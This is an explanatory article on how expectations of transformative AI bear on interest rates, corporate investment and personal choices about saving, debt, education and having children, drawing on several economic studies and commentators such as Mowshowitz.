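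Interest rates have tended to fall on news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, in some cases by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. If investors had simply expected faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, yields should have risen.

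One explanation is that the releases made investors less worried about extreme outcomes. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release would have lowered the yearly chance of such an outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Another is that AI makes government debt safer because it is expected to raise tax revenue. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* explores this idea. A third is that the gains go to people who are already rich and save much of what they get, while everyone else expects to be poorer. If so, falling rates would point to concentrated abundance, the scenario in which savings matter most. Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot show which explanation is right.

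*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much of the AI's labour it controls. People therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. Lenders give up part of that opportunity and want compensation, so one-year interest rates in the model rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. High rates could therefore mean that people are very eager to save, rather than that they have stopped saving.

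Share prices are even harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth could raise profits but also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them. Companies' spending may be more revealing. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about twice that in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Their managers seem to expect much more from AI than bond buyers do, and both groups have a lot of money at stake.

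### Whether people have changed what they save

There is little sign that the public has taken Musk's advice. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, 55% of American adults had saved enough to cover three months of expenses, down from 59% in 2021. He attributes the low figure partly to inflation and weak wage growth, and the decline began before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

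Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, has said that he puts nothing into a retirement account because he does not expect the world to last long enough for him to use it. Mowshowitz mentions a well-known precedent from the Cold War. Staff at the RAND Corporation, which planned American nuclear strategy, are said to have skipped their pension contributions because they did not expect to live long enough to need the money. An employee who was 30 in 1960 would have turned 65 in 1995, after the Cold War had ended without a nuclear war.

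Better evidence comes from people who came to expect a longer or shorter life. Chow and colleagues cite a study from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment reached their area. In an experiment there, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly gloomy beliefs about how long they would live. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills people at around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

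These studies suggest that people who expect to die sooner save less. But a medical test result is far more certain than any forecast about AI, and it applies to one person rather than everyone. Evidence about shared dangers is weaker. In a comparison of 19 developed countries in the 1980s, people tended to save less where fear of nuclear war was greater, but many other differences between the countries could explain this.

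### Which choices a person can undo

Saving has option value because a person who saves a dollar can still decide to spend it next year, while spending it can't be undone. Even money in an American retirement account is fairly easy to reach. Mowshowitz notes that emptying one early takes about a week and costs a 10% penalty plus the tax due. He thinks the tax advantages outweigh the penalty within a few years.

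People can also make up for a short pause in saving, especially if they are young. Suppose a 30-year-old plans to save the same amount every year until 67, at a real return of 3%. If she stops for five years, she can reach her target by saving 26% more in each remaining year. Someone who starts the same plan at 55 would need to save 85% more after a five-year pause. Both might also lose employer contributions, which they could not recover later.

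Some spending has a deadline too, and people who decide to spend more because of AI would do well to start with that. A trip with an 85-year-old grandmother may be impossible in five years, while a television will probably be better and cheaper by then.

Debt is much harder to reverse than saving. Mowshowitz advises against borrowing in the expectation of never having to repay, with a partial exception for mortgages. A borrower who plans to repay a loan in 2033 if the world still exists has to keep enough money to do so, and therefore gains little by borrowing. If she spends it all, she will struggle to repay in an ordinary future, and struggle more under concentrated abundance, where she would owe the money after losing her wages. A long fixed-rate mortgage is safer because she gets a house, and she would benefit if fear or optimism about AI later pushed interest rates up. But if she loses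 her job, she can also lose the house.

Education pays off mainly through wages, so, unlike savings, it would lose much of its financial value under concentrated abundance. In an ordinary future, a degree could raise someone's income for forty years. A student who leaves at 19 can return at 25, but by then she may have children or a job she cannot afford to give up. Choosing a subject for its value in an AI economy is also risky. Mowshowitz suggested learning to code, which looks less useful now that AI writes so much code. A broad or short course leaves more room to change direction than a long and specialised one.

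Having children is the hardest of these choices to undo, whichever way a person decides. Some people who expect AGI soon advise women not to rush, because they think fertility medicine in the 2030s will make pregnancy in the forties about as routine as it now is in the thirties. A woman who is 36 in 2026 and waits until 2034 will be 44. If the treatments are late, as they may well be given how long clinical trials take, she could lose the chance for good. Freezing her eggs would keep the option partly open, but it is expensive and does not guarantee a child. Mowshowitz advises people to have children even if they fear the worst, and says he would rather exist for a short time than never exist.
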